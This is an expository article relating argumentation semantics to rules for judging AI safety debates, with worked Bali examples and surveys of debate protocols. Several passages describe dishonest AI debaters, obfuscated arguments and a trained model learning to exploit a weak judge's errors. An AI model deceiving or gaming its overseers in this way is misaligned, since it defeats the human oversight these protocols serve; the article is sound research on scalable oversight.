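# Argumentation semantics as rules for deciding who wins an AI debate

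## Claims, attacks and the standard semantics

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a supervisor to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and names a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents this as a simple game in which both debaters see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the winner, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that a judge who could never have worked out the answer can still settle the narrow point on which the debaters end up disagreeing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debaters who focus on flaws in each other's arguments until they have reduced the original question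 to something a human can judge directly.

A debate game needs a rule for who wins. In the board game Go, which Irving and colleagues use as their model, a novice who could not choose between two moves can still count the score at the end. An argument in ordinary language has no score to count. Irving and colleagues suggest instructions for the judge such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", but this leaves open how to treat a claim that one debater attacked, the other defended and the first attacked again. A judge who goes by overall impression can also be manipulated. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit the prior beliefs and biases that people bring to judging. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer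 (2025) treat the choice of rule as a design problem. The judge commits to a rule in advance, and the debaters play to win under it. A good rule is one that usually gives the win to the side that ought to have it.

Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, have studied a closely related problem since the 1990s. They ask which arguments a reasonable person can accept, given a record of which arguments attack which. Much of the field builds on the abstract theory of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, as Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin note in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*.

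### Dung's framework

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starts with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrates it with an imaginary quarrel. (In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an old conclusion.) Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first man's government does not recognise hers either. Dung observes that neither can claim victory at this point, because each complaint applies equally to the side making it. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has the last word.

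Dung represents the quarrel as a graph. An *argumentation framework* is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them; the pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. If the opening charge is p, the reply q and the rejoinder r, then AR = {p, q, r} and attacks = {(p, q), (q, p), (r, q)}. The framework does not include the content of the arguments. A *semantics* is a rule that takes a framework and returns the sets of arguments that someone could accept together. Each of these sets is an *extension*.

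Dung builds his semantics from two conditions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In the quarrel, {p, r} is conflict-free, but {p, q} is not, because q attacks p. A set *defends* an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of the set attacks that attacker. For example, {r} defends p because r attacks q, the only argument that attacks p. Every set, including the empty set, defends an argument that nothing attacks.

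An *admissible set* is a conflict-free set that defends all its own members. It represents a position that a person could hold without self-contradiction and with an answer to every recorded attack on it. Admissibility is a weak requirement, which even the empty set always meets because it has no members to defend. The notion is useful because of what Dung calls the Fundamental Lemma, which shows that if an admissible set defends a further argument, adding that argument leaves the set admissible, and the larger set still defends everything the smaller one did. One can therefore extend a position one defended argument at a time without undermining the arguments already in it.

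The four standard semantics all pick out admissible sets, with different further conditions.

- A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Dung's gloss is a confident reasoner who believes everything he can defend.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. It is unique, and it lies inside every other complete extension.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no further arguments can enlarge without making it inadmissible. There may be several.
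- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. There may be several, or none.

"Smallest" and "largest" here concern inclusion, so two preferred extensions can differ in size as long as neither contains the other.

Dung also expresses these definitions using a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. A conflict-free set S is admissible when S ⊆ F(S) and complete when S = F(S), so a complete extension is a fixed point of F, a set that F returns unchanged. The grounded extension is the least fixed point, and in a finite framework it can be found by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. In the quarrel, F(∅) = {r}, because only r has no attackers. Next, F({r}) = {p, r}, because r attacks the only attacker of p. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {p, r} and the first speaker has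 made his case.

Suppose instead that the quarrel had ended after the second move. Now p and q attack each other, so each has an attacker, F(∅) = ∅, and the grounded extension is empty. The second speaker does not win, even though she spoke last. She would win under a plain last-unrefuted rule, which gives victory to the debater who made the last unrefuted claim on the line actually played, so the two approaches give different results even on a debate two moves long.

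### The same thing in labels

An extension lists the winners and lumps all the losers together. For judging a debate that is often too coarse, because a claim that the other side has refuted is in a different state from a claim caught in a standoff. Labellings keep the two apart. Each argument gets exactly one of three labels: *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter, give the two conditions that make a labelling complete:

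- an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out;
- an argument is out if and only if at least one of its attackers is in.

An argument that satisfies neither condition is undecided. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, hold that one should be able to say why one accepts an argument, why one rejects it, or why there are insufficient grounds to do either. The third label is needed for an argument whose only attacker is itself. Such an argument cannot be in, because its attacker would have to be out, and it cannot be out, because its attacker would have to be in. It must therefore be undecided, and Wu and Caminada compare the case to the liar paradox.

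Complete labellings and complete extensions match one to one. To turn an extension into a labelling, mark its members in, mark everything they attack out, and mark the rest undecided; to go back, collect the arguments marked in. The other semantics then amount to a choice among complete labellings. The grounded labelling has the fewest arguments in, which turns out to mean that it also has the fewest out and the most undecided. A preferred labelling has as many in as possible, and a stable labelling has none undecided. (As before, few and many are a matter of inclusion.)

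The grounded labelling is the one that people most often compute, and the procedure is short enough to do by hand:

1. Mark in every argument that has no attackers.
2. Mark out every argument that an in argument attacks.
3. Among the arguments still without a label, mark in those whose attackers are all out, and then mark out whatever these newly accepted arguments attack.
4. Repeat step 3 until it changes nothing, and mark everything left over undecided.

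Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with an exchange about where to go on holiday, part of which shows how the procedure works. One debater proposes Bali, the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the first answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Nothing attacks the point about expedited service, so it is labelled in, and the objection it attacks is labelled out. The Bali proposal has no other attacker, so it is labelled in as well. This is *reinstatement*: an attacked argument is in once all its attackers are out. The Bali proposal is the *root claim*, the top claim, whose label decides the winner. Because it is in, the *proponent*, who defends it, wins, and the *opponent*, who attacks it, loses.

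Each round of the procedure either labels a new argument or ends the computation, so it takes at most about as many rounds as there are arguments. Current systems built on language models use grounded semantics partly because it takes so little computation. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) applies it to fact-checking. Each piece of retrieved evidence becomes an argument, and a language model marks the pairs that contradict each other. In each pair, the more credible item attacks the less credible one, and a tie produces no attack. The system computes the grounded extension by iterating from the empty set, then passes the result and the evidence to a model that gives the final answer. Because an attacker is always more credible than its target, the attacks cannot form a cycle, and no item of evidence ends up undecided.

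### One graph, four verdicts

The semantics can give different results when attacks form a circle, as an example with three arguments shows. Suppose a and b attack each other, and b also attacks c. A small change gives the holiday debate this structure. The root claim c is that the traveller should go to Bali. The opponent argues in b that the passport will come too late, because the passport office quotes eight weeks. The proponent argues in a that it will come in time, because a courier quotes two. The two estimates contradict each other, so a and b attack each other, but only b attacks c directly.

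Five sets are conflict-free: ∅, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. All except {c} are admissible. The set {c} fails because b attacks c and nothing in the set attacks b. The sets {a} and {b} are admissible because a and b each attack their only attacker, and in {a, c} the argument a also defends c by attacking b.

The complete extensions among the four sets are ∅, {b} and {a, c}. The set {a} is not complete because it defends c but does not contain it. The set {b} defends no argument outside itself. The empty set defends nothing, because all three arguments have an attacker and it attacks none of them.

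The smallest complete extension is ∅, so this is the grounded extension. The labelling procedure gives the same result. It marks all three arguments undecided because each has an attacker. The preferred extensions are {a, c} and {b}. Both are also stable, since {a, c} attacks b, the only argument outside it, and b attacks both a and c. The grounded semantics therefore leaves the debate about Bali unresolved, while the preferred and stable semantics allow two coherent resolutions, one in which the traveller goes to Bali and one in which the traveller does not.

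When a semantics gives several extensions, a winner rule has to turn them into one answer. The two basic options are *credulous acceptance*, which accepts an argument if it belongs to at least one extension, and *skeptical acceptance*, which accepts it only if it belongs to every extension.

| Semantics | Extensions | Arguments in at least one | Arguments in every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | ∅, {a, c}, {b} | a, b, c | none |
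| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Preferred | {a, c}, {b} | a, b, c | none |
| Stable | {a, c}, {b} | a, b, c | none |

Bali wins if the proponent needs only credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, but not if the rule requires skeptical acceptance, which the objection to Bali also lacks. The two standards put the burden of persuasion on different sides, and the graph provides no reason to prefer either standard.

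Credulous acceptance is a weak requirement. Since every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension, a proponent can meet it by exhibiting one admissible set that contains the root claim, and rival claims can all meet it. In *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026) read extensions as alternative viewpoints on the same situation. They give a medical example with three stable extensions, which correspond to starting treatment X, starting treatment Y and waiting for more data. They remark that all three options are credulously accepted, which tells a doctor little about any of them.

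Credulous acceptance is a low standard, but it can be very hard to check. Fichte and colleagues use a standard translation that turns a logical formula into a framework. Each variable becomes two arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. Each clause, a condition that certain variable settings satisfy, becomes an argument that attacks the argument for the whole formula, and each setting attacks the clauses it satisfies. The whole-formula argument is then credulously accepted, under complete or stable semantics, exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of a problem with no known fast method for all cases. Each mutual attack allows a choice between two arguments, so a graph with many of them has an enormous number of combinations to search.

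Dung points out that skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics can differ from grounded acceptance, although neither accepts any arguments in the Bali graph. Suppose we keep the mutual attack between a and b, let both of them attack c, and let c attack a fourth argument d. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}. Since d is in both, it is skeptically accepted, but the grounded extension is still empty. A floating conclusion has a similar structure, with every extension supporting it by different and conflicting arguments. Grounded semantics is more cautious because everything in the grounded extension is in every preferred extension, but the reverse can fail.

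### Which semantics always give an answer

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. Not every complete extension is preferred, since ∅ is complete but not preferred in the Bali graph. Not every preferred extension is stable either. Suppose we add two arguments d and e to that graph, where c attacks d, d attacks e and e attacks c. The resulting framework, which Baroni and colleagues use in the handbook chapter, has two preferred extensions, {a} and {b, d}, but only {b, d} is stable. Accepting a rules out b, and the remaining arguments c, d and e attack one another in a cycle of three, so there is no consistent way to mark each of them in or out.

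Every framework has a grounded extension, which is also complete, and at least one preferred extension, but some frameworks have no stable extension. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) restates this and opens with an example that has no stable extension. A murder suspect has an alibi, which attacks the claim of guilt. A witness says the suspect was at the scene, which attacks the alibi. The witness is unreliable, so the paper models the testimony as an argument that attacks itself. A stable extension must contain or attack every argument, but it can't contain the testimony, which attacks itself, and no other argument attacks the testimony. The only complete extension is empty, so the grounded, complete and preferred semantics all leave guilt undecided.

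Dung used game theory to argue that a situation can be perfectly intelligible and still have no stable extension. Some researchers had taken the lack of one as a sign of a fault in the knowledge base. The stable extensions of a suitable framework coincide with the solutions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined for games in which players form coalitions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game had a solution, but about twenty years later a ten-person game was found that has none, and it models a meaningful economic system.

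That is a fair defence of the frameworks, but it does not make stable semantics a safer rule for choosing the winner. If there are no extensions, every argument is trivially in all of them, so under a careless definition of skeptical acceptance both debaters would be right. Baroni and colleagues avoid this by applying the two notions of acceptance only when there is at least one extension. Preferred semantics always gives an extension, but for a bare circle of three arguments that extension is empty. Some researchers have designed other semantics that accept arguments even in circles of odd length.

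The choice of semantics can affect the outcome of a finite debate only if its attacks form a cycle. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means no cycle, has exactly one complete extension, and that this extension is also grounded, preferred and stable.

### What goes in and what comes out

Baroni and colleagues describe three steps: construct the arguments and the attacks between them, apply a semantics, and read off which conclusions stand. Dung's theory covers only the second step, so it starts from a graph that someone has already drawn. Heckett and Conitzer name this as a key difference from their own work on debate, since argumentation theory takes as given which arguments defeat which. Whoever draws the arrow between a and b has already decided that the courier's two weeks contradicts the passport office's eight, a judgment that depends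 on facts about passports.

Acceptance under these semantics shows that a statement can be defended, not that it is true. Dung calls a statement believable "if it can be argued successfully against attacking arguments", and illustrates this with a standard example from default reasoning. In one argument, Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican; in the other, he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Whatever Nixon actually thought of war, the two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, one for each view.

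In AI debate, the gap between a defensible claim and a true one matters most where an attack is missing. All four semantics accept a false claim that nobody attacks. Irving and colleagues' method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and where that holds, a capable opponent will supply the missing attack. The assumption does not always hold. Li and colleagues describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the other side cannot efficiently refute. If the opponent enters no effective reply, such an argument is marked "in" on the first pass.

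## How AI debate protocols pick a winner

An argumentation framework can include every attack anyone wants to record, but the judge of a debate between two AI systems has to pick a winner from far fewer, often only those made in one short exchange. Designers of debate protocols therefore have to decide who may reply to what, when the debate ends, and how the judge should treat an unanswered claim.

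### The 2018 rule

Irving and colleagues tell the judge to reward the most useful true statement, but that instruction alone does little to determine who wins. Most of their rule for picking a winner consists of expectations about how the debaters will play. They explain these with a debate about where to go on vacation, and the dispute over Bali and the passport is the second half of that debate.

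1. Alice answers "Alaska". From this alone the judge cannot tell whether some other place would be better.
2. Bob answers "Bali". The judge can't search through every destination but can compare two of them, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead.
3. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this, and now Alice is ahead.
4. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Bob is ahead again.

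If the judge could rank any pair of destinations correctly, the first two moves would be enough. Bob would answer any weaker destination with a better one, so Alice could win only by naming the best. The debate needs later moves because the judge may not know about a destination's flaws, or about the answers to those flaws.

The judge in this example changes sides at every move and may feel confident each time. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide. They also propose checking whether a debate is converging by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings the judge at the end, the debate has not converged and its result means little.

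The debaters also have to stay on one line of argument. Suppose Alice's second statement had been "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Hawaii is warm and lies within the United States, so it may well be a better choice than Alaska or Bali. According to Irving and colleagues, Alice should still lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and she has not dealt with it. They admit that this would be an odd way to treat people who learn from each other as they talk, but they are concerned with what the debaters learn over many rounds of training. If a late switch to Hawaii loses, a debater who knows about Hawaii has a reason to open with it.

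A debate that follows one line of argument leaves out most of the relevant points. In the example, nobody mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. The full reason for the answer is a tree of all the points and counterpoints. That tree is too big to show to anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is still evidence about which opening was better.

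For the same reason, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive human debates, by contrast, speakers lose credit for any argument they fail to answer. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find their version unintuitive. If Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

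### Rounds that narrow the dispute

Human debaters could easily avoid giving a definite answer when they were free to write whatever they liked. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates over tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. In one exchange, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand a question about the density of the ice, then asked a new one. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes, so they wrote stricter rules.

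1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write an argument for their side at the same time, made up of two to four subclaims. The argument, together with the claim or objection it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then raise objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it, which adds it to that debater's own argument, or challenges it. Challenging an objection means being willing to stake the debate on it.
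4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the disputed point and the other defends the objection.
5. Each new round uses up one step of a fixed depth limit. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
6. When the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim in the final round is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

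In this way, a disagreement about the number of primes up to 20 can shrink to one about the primes between 5 and 10. The judge may consult earlier rounds to see what the words mean, but should rule on the final round.

Whoever chooses the objection in step 4 determines which line the debate follows. The team had not settled on a method for choosing, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes later described a different arrangement, in which either debater can give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will earn those points back on reaching it, but a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to search a sound argument will never recover them.

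Deciding a debate on one small claim creates another problem, because a small claim taken out of context is easy to reinterpret. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it, and a dishonest debater could defend one step with the first meaning and the next step with the second. Barnes and colleagues respond with *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the disputed words. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterward, so it cannot tell which meaning will be convenient. It must either commit to one meaning, which exposes the step that needs the other, or answer inconsistently, which the questioner can show to the judge.

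### The last-unrefuted rule

The last-unrefuted rule is a simplified reconstruction of what the two protocols have in common, though neither contains it explicitly. It is useful because we can compare it directly with the semantics of argumentation theory.

Under the 2018 rule, a debater who changes the subject loses, so a finished debate is a chain of claims c₀, c₁, …, cₙ, in which c₀ is the root claim and each later claim attacks the one before it. The chain ends when the debater whose turn it is has no useful attack on cₙ and resigns, so the author of cₙ wins. Under the 2019 rules, the outcome of the deepest round decides all the rounds above it. If we replace the judge's decision in that round with a presumption that a claim stands when the other side had the chance to refute it and did not, the result is similar to the 2018 one, because the winner is whoever made the last unrefuted claim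 in the line of argument the debaters actually followed.

If the debaters take strict turns, the proponent makes c₀, c₂, c₄ and so on, and therefore wins exactly when n is even. In the vacation debate, c₀ is Alaska, c₁ is Bali, c₂ is the late passport and c₃ is the expedited service. Here n is 3, so Bob, the opponent, wins.

The labelling procedure for grounded semantics gives the same verdict on such a chain. Nothing attacks cₙ, so it is in. The claim it attacks is out, the claim before that is in by reinstatement, and the labels alternate back to the root. Because a chain contains no cycle, the complete, preferred and stable semantics give the same result. The last-unrefuted rule is therefore consistent with argumentation theory as long as the chain contains every argument that matters.

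In the vacation debate, Alaska and Bali are rival answers, so one could just as well say that they attack each other as that only Bali attacks Alaska. If they attack each other, then after Bob's last move the expedited service would still be in and the late passport out, but grounded semantics would mark both Alaska and Bali undecided. The last-unrefuted rule gives Bob the win because it records only Bali's attack on Alaska. Leaving out Alaska's attack on Bali needs a justification from outside the chain, in this case the judge's view that Bali's warmth makes it the better of the two.

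The reconstruction also leaves out the judge's own opinion. In both protocols, a debater can make the last claim and still lose because the judge does not believe it. Under the 2019 rules, the judge may decide that a claim was better without an objection, even if nobody answered that objection. Those rules also do not force the debaters to take turns as attacker. Either side's objection can become the next round, so whether n is odd or even no longer identifies the winner.

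In another departure, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one of the debaters is trying to be as helpful as possible and makes only true claims. Compelling evidence that a debater lied is then enough to decide the debate, even if the lie was not the last thing said. The judge can also accept anything both debaters agree on. Both debaters may be lying, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change which strategy is best, provided that the judge favours an honest debater over every kind of dishonest one more than half the time. They are less sure how it affects training, where a debater may need some reward for becoming less dishonest before it is capable of complete honesty.

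### When the last word tracks the truth

People who work on debate have objected that treating unrefuted statements as established gives the last speaker an advantage. A refutation also counts as decisive until someone refutes it, and no one can reply to the last speaker.

Many debates would settle nothing if judges followed the simpler rule of dropping the presumption and relying on their own opinion of the evidence. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the total of eight. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and Bob disputes one of them. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob disputes one pair, and the judge adds the pair and finds that Alice was right. The judge has checked two of the eight numbers, so Alice's total follows only if the judge also accepts the subtotals that Bob didn't dispute. Barnes makes the same point to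 Filan, saying that a transcript need not be convincing unless the reader assumes the unchallenged answers were correct.

So some presumption in favour of unchallenged claims seems unavoidable, but it is clearly unsafe when the debate has a fixed number of turns and nobody checks the final claim. If the vacation debate stops after three statements, Alice wins by raising the passport problem. If it stops after four, Bob wins by citing the expedited service. If it stops after five, Alice could say that the passport office has suspended the expedited service, and she would win whether or not this was true. The objection is right about this kind of rule, because the number of turns decides who wins.

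Letting the debaters continue until one resigns would give Alice the last word only if Bob had no effective reply. But a debater trained purely to win has little reason ever to resign, since resigning guarantees defeat and another statement might work. Bob could always add that Bali has nicer beaches, which may be true but doesn't get the passport there sooner. Someone has to notice that this doesn't answer Alice, and in practice someone has to set a limit on the debate.

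What rescues the last word is a judge who can check it. Irving and colleagues use a mathematical model in which the judge is a fast procedure H that looks at the question q and the statements and returns yes or no. In a debate of two statements, Alice picks x to get a yes and Bob then picks y to get a no. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some x for which every possible reply y still leaves the judge saying yes. Bob always speaks last in this game, but that doesn't help him if Alice has such an x. One can reason backwards through longer debates in the same way. If the judge recognises a bad final statement, the last speaker needs a good one, and the speaker before that can win by making a claim to which no good reply exists.

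This reasoning works only if the debaters find the good replies. If Bob overlooks the flaw in Alice's argument, or attacks a sound part of it, Alice's last claim may be true and easy to check while her answer to the original question is false. Barnes tells Filan that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the other side raised the relevant criticisms. Even a capable opponent may have no reply to an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate.

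Debaters may also leave an objection unchallenged for strategic reasons, which can mislead the judge. When a debate under the 2019 rules ends with rounds to spare, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that any conceded objection was probably valid and that there are no obvious objections to the other claims. They sensibly drop this instruction at a depth limit of zero, because nobody can then contest the last objections. But they doubt the instruction even when rounds remain. An honest debater might expect to win 90 percent of the time after conceding a bad objection, but only 80 percent of the time after challenging it, since the judge might get the new round wrong. Conceding is then the better move, and the judge will wrongly infer that the objection was sound. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning as things stand instead benefits from trying any objection that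 would succeed more than 10 percent of the time.

Moving second was an advantage in a small experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels in all, the honest program won 67.4 percent of games when it moved first and 81.5 percent when it moved second and so revealed the last pixel. The gap came from being able to adapt to the other side's moves, not from a last-unrefuted rule, since the classifier took all six pixels into account. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program's win rate rose to 87.4 percent moving first and 90.4 percent moving second, which cut the gap from 14 points to 3. Making debaters commit early seems to remove much of the benefit of moving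 second, at least in a game this simple.

Human debating leagues have also had to make it harder for the last speaker to win with an argument the other side had no chance to answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from 2026, describes the rules American policy debate uses. Speakers may introduce new arguments in the opening speeches but not in the four rebuttals that close the round, and judges know to ignore new topics in the final speech. The speaking order also flips for the rebuttals, so that the side with the burden of proof speaks first and last. A comment on the post suggests letting an AI debater give up some of its reward for another round, so that an opponent who saves a bad argument for the end can't count on it going unanswered.

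### Protocols of 2025 and 2026

In newer protocols, the outcome no longer depends entirely on one sub-dispute. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still follows a single line of argument. One debater, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the prover picks one to pursue further. But every round has its own reward, which depends on whether the prover correctly predicts if the estimates are too high or too low, and the final payoff is the sum of these rewards. The last round compares an estimate with human judgment. The stakes grow by a constant factor from round to round, so late rounds still count most, and an honest prover can recover all its earlier losses in one of them.

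*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) omits the narrowing. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and in one version Alice gets a rebuttal. A weaker language model reads the whole exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. Because the judge is asked to assess the answer and not the reasoning, Bob should lose whenever the answer is correct, even if he exposes a real mistake in the working.

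The order of speaking still matters. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob has a clear advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, and the team had to limit the length of the critiques to keep him from dominating. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but adding a rebuttal from Alice compensated for this. The rebuttal gives Alice the last word but doesn't guarantee that she wins. The judge still has to decide which of Bob's criticisms she has answered and whether the rest are enough to reject her answer.

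## Working out the verdict on a tree without cycles

A debate that follows one line of argument records a single attack on each claim, though the debaters could usually have made others. Suppose we write down all the possible attacks, with the root claim at the top and each claim's attackers beneath it. As long as no claim appears twice, the result is a tree, and the grounded labelling procedure becomes a single pass from the bottom up. The leaves are in because nothing attacks them, and every other claim is in exactly when all its attackers are out. We label each claim's attackers before we reach the claim itself, so nothing stays undecided.

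*Debate algorithm*, a page on the teaching site Wikiversity, describes the same procedure in different terms. An argument is "sustained" if it has no sustained objections and "refuted" if it has at least one. A function of a few lines can work this out by calling itself on each objection and stopping as soon as it finds a sustained one. Refuted objections have no effect, however many there are. Wikidebate, a site for collaborative debates, had a button that coloured arguments by this method, but the project removed it after some argument about whether it was useful. The colours may only show which side had more time to write objections.

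### Seven arguments about Bali

Suppose the proponent says that the traveller should spend February in Bali, and that these are all the relevant arguments:

- R, the root claim: the traveller should go to Bali.
- B1 attacks R: the passport will not arrive in time.
- C1 attacks B1: the expedited service takes only two weeks.
- B2 attacks R: February is in the rainy season, so rain will ruin the trip.
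- C2 attacks B2: the rainy season is over by the end of January.
- D1 attacks C2: weather records show that it lasts into March.
- C3 attacks B2: the rain comes in short showers and leaves most of the day dry.

The leaves are C1, C3 and D1, so all three are in. C1 puts B1 out, and D1 puts C2 out. B2 is also out because, although its attacker C2 is out, its other attacker, C3, is in. Both attackers of R are out, so R is in and the proponent wins.

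The accepted set is {R, C1, C3, D1}. It has no internal attacks, and it attacks each of the three arguments outside it, so it is a stable extension and therefore also preferred and complete. It is also the grounded extension. The grounded computation starts from the empty set, accepts C1, C3 and D1 in the first round, adds R in the second, and adds nothing in the third.

Suppose the debaters play out a single line. The opponent attacks R with B2, the proponent answers with C2, and the opponent replies with D1. The proponent has no answer to the weather records, so the opponent wins under the last-unrefuted rule. The proponent had a good case but lost by answering B2 with C2 instead of C3, which would have ended the debate at once in the proponent's favour.

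The tree's only other complete lines are R, B1, C1 and R, B2, C3, and the proponent wins both. If each debater chose at random among the available attacks, the opponent would pick B2 half the time and the proponent would then pick C2 half the time, so the last-unrefuted rule would name the wrong winner in a quarter of debates.

### Why the four semantics agree

All four semantics accept the same set here because, by Dung's theorem, they do so on every finite graph without cycles. One can prove this case of the theorem by induction.

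The height of an argument is the length of the longest chain of attacks that ends at it. C1 has height 0, C2 has height 1 and R has height 3. Every height is finite in a finite graph without cycles, because a chain cannot visit the same argument twice. We can use heights to show that the rules for complete labellings allow only one label for each argument.

1. An argument of height 0 has no attackers. "All its attackers are out" is then trivially true, so every complete labelling marks it in.
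2. Take an argument of height h, where h is at least 1, and suppose that every complete labelling gives the same labels, all of them in or out, to the arguments of smaller height. All the attackers of our argument have smaller height. If they are all out, the argument has to be in. If at least one is in, the argument has to be out.

So there is exactly one complete labelling, and it leaves nothing undecided. Its extension is therefore the only grounded, preferred and stable extension. It is grounded because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. It is preferred because at least one preferred extension exists and every preferred extension is complete. It is stable because the labelling leaves nothing undecided, and there is no other stable extension because every stable extension is complete.

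Dung's own proof goes in the other direction, from an argument back to its attackers. Suppose the grounded extension neither contains nor attacks some argument A. Since the extension does not defend A, A has an attacker B that the extension does not attack. B is not in the extension, because the extension would then attack A. So the extension neither contains nor attacks B, and by the same reasoning B has an attacker of the same kind, and so on without end. This is impossible if the framework has no infinite chain of attacks. The proof does not require the framework to be finite, so it also covers a debate in which each claim has infinitely many possible replies, provided every line of replies eventually ends.

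Neither proof requires a tree. A claim may attack several others, as long as no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point. On a tree, every claim helps only one side, because only one route leads from it to the root. If D1 attacked B1 as well as C2, it would be two attacks away from R by one route and three by the other, so it would both indirectly defend R and indirectly attack it. Dung calls such an argument controversial, but the theorem still holds when there is one.

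The semantics can agree even when a graph has a cycle. Baroni and colleagues give the example of an unattacked argument a that attacks b, where b and c attack each other. Since a is in, b is out and c is in, so the cycle makes no difference. In general, though, agreement is hard to check. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, note that deciding whether the preferred and stable semantics coincide on a finite framework is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than satisfiability. They look for structural conditions that guarantee agreement, so that this check isn't needed. The simplest is having no cycles, which a computer can test for quickly.

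The theorem fails for some rules outside Dung's four. Naive semantics, which Baroni and colleagues include in their survey, accepts any conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, and ignores the direction of attacks. On the Bali tree it allows {B1, B2, D1}, which keeps both objections and disregards the replies to them. This makes it a bad rule for judging debates. Among semantics that respect the direction of attack, most that anyone would consider give the same verdict on a tree, and the standard four certainly do.

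### Perfect play gives the same answer

The last-unrefuted rule gave the wrong winner in the Bali debate because the proponent played badly. If both sides play perfectly, its verdict always matches the labels.

We can treat the debate as a game in which the proponent states R and the players then take turns choosing an attacker of the last claim. A player who has no attacker to choose loses. We can show by induction that, with perfect play, the player who made a claim wins from there exactly when the claim is in. If the claim has no attackers, the other player loses at once, and the claim is in. If one of its attackers is in, the other player chooses that attacker and wins, and the claim is out. If all its attackers are out, every choice loses for the other player, and the claim is in.

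Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, show how close the two ideas are by writing each as a one-line logic program:

defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), ¬defeated(Y)

win(X) ← move(X, Y), ¬win(Y)

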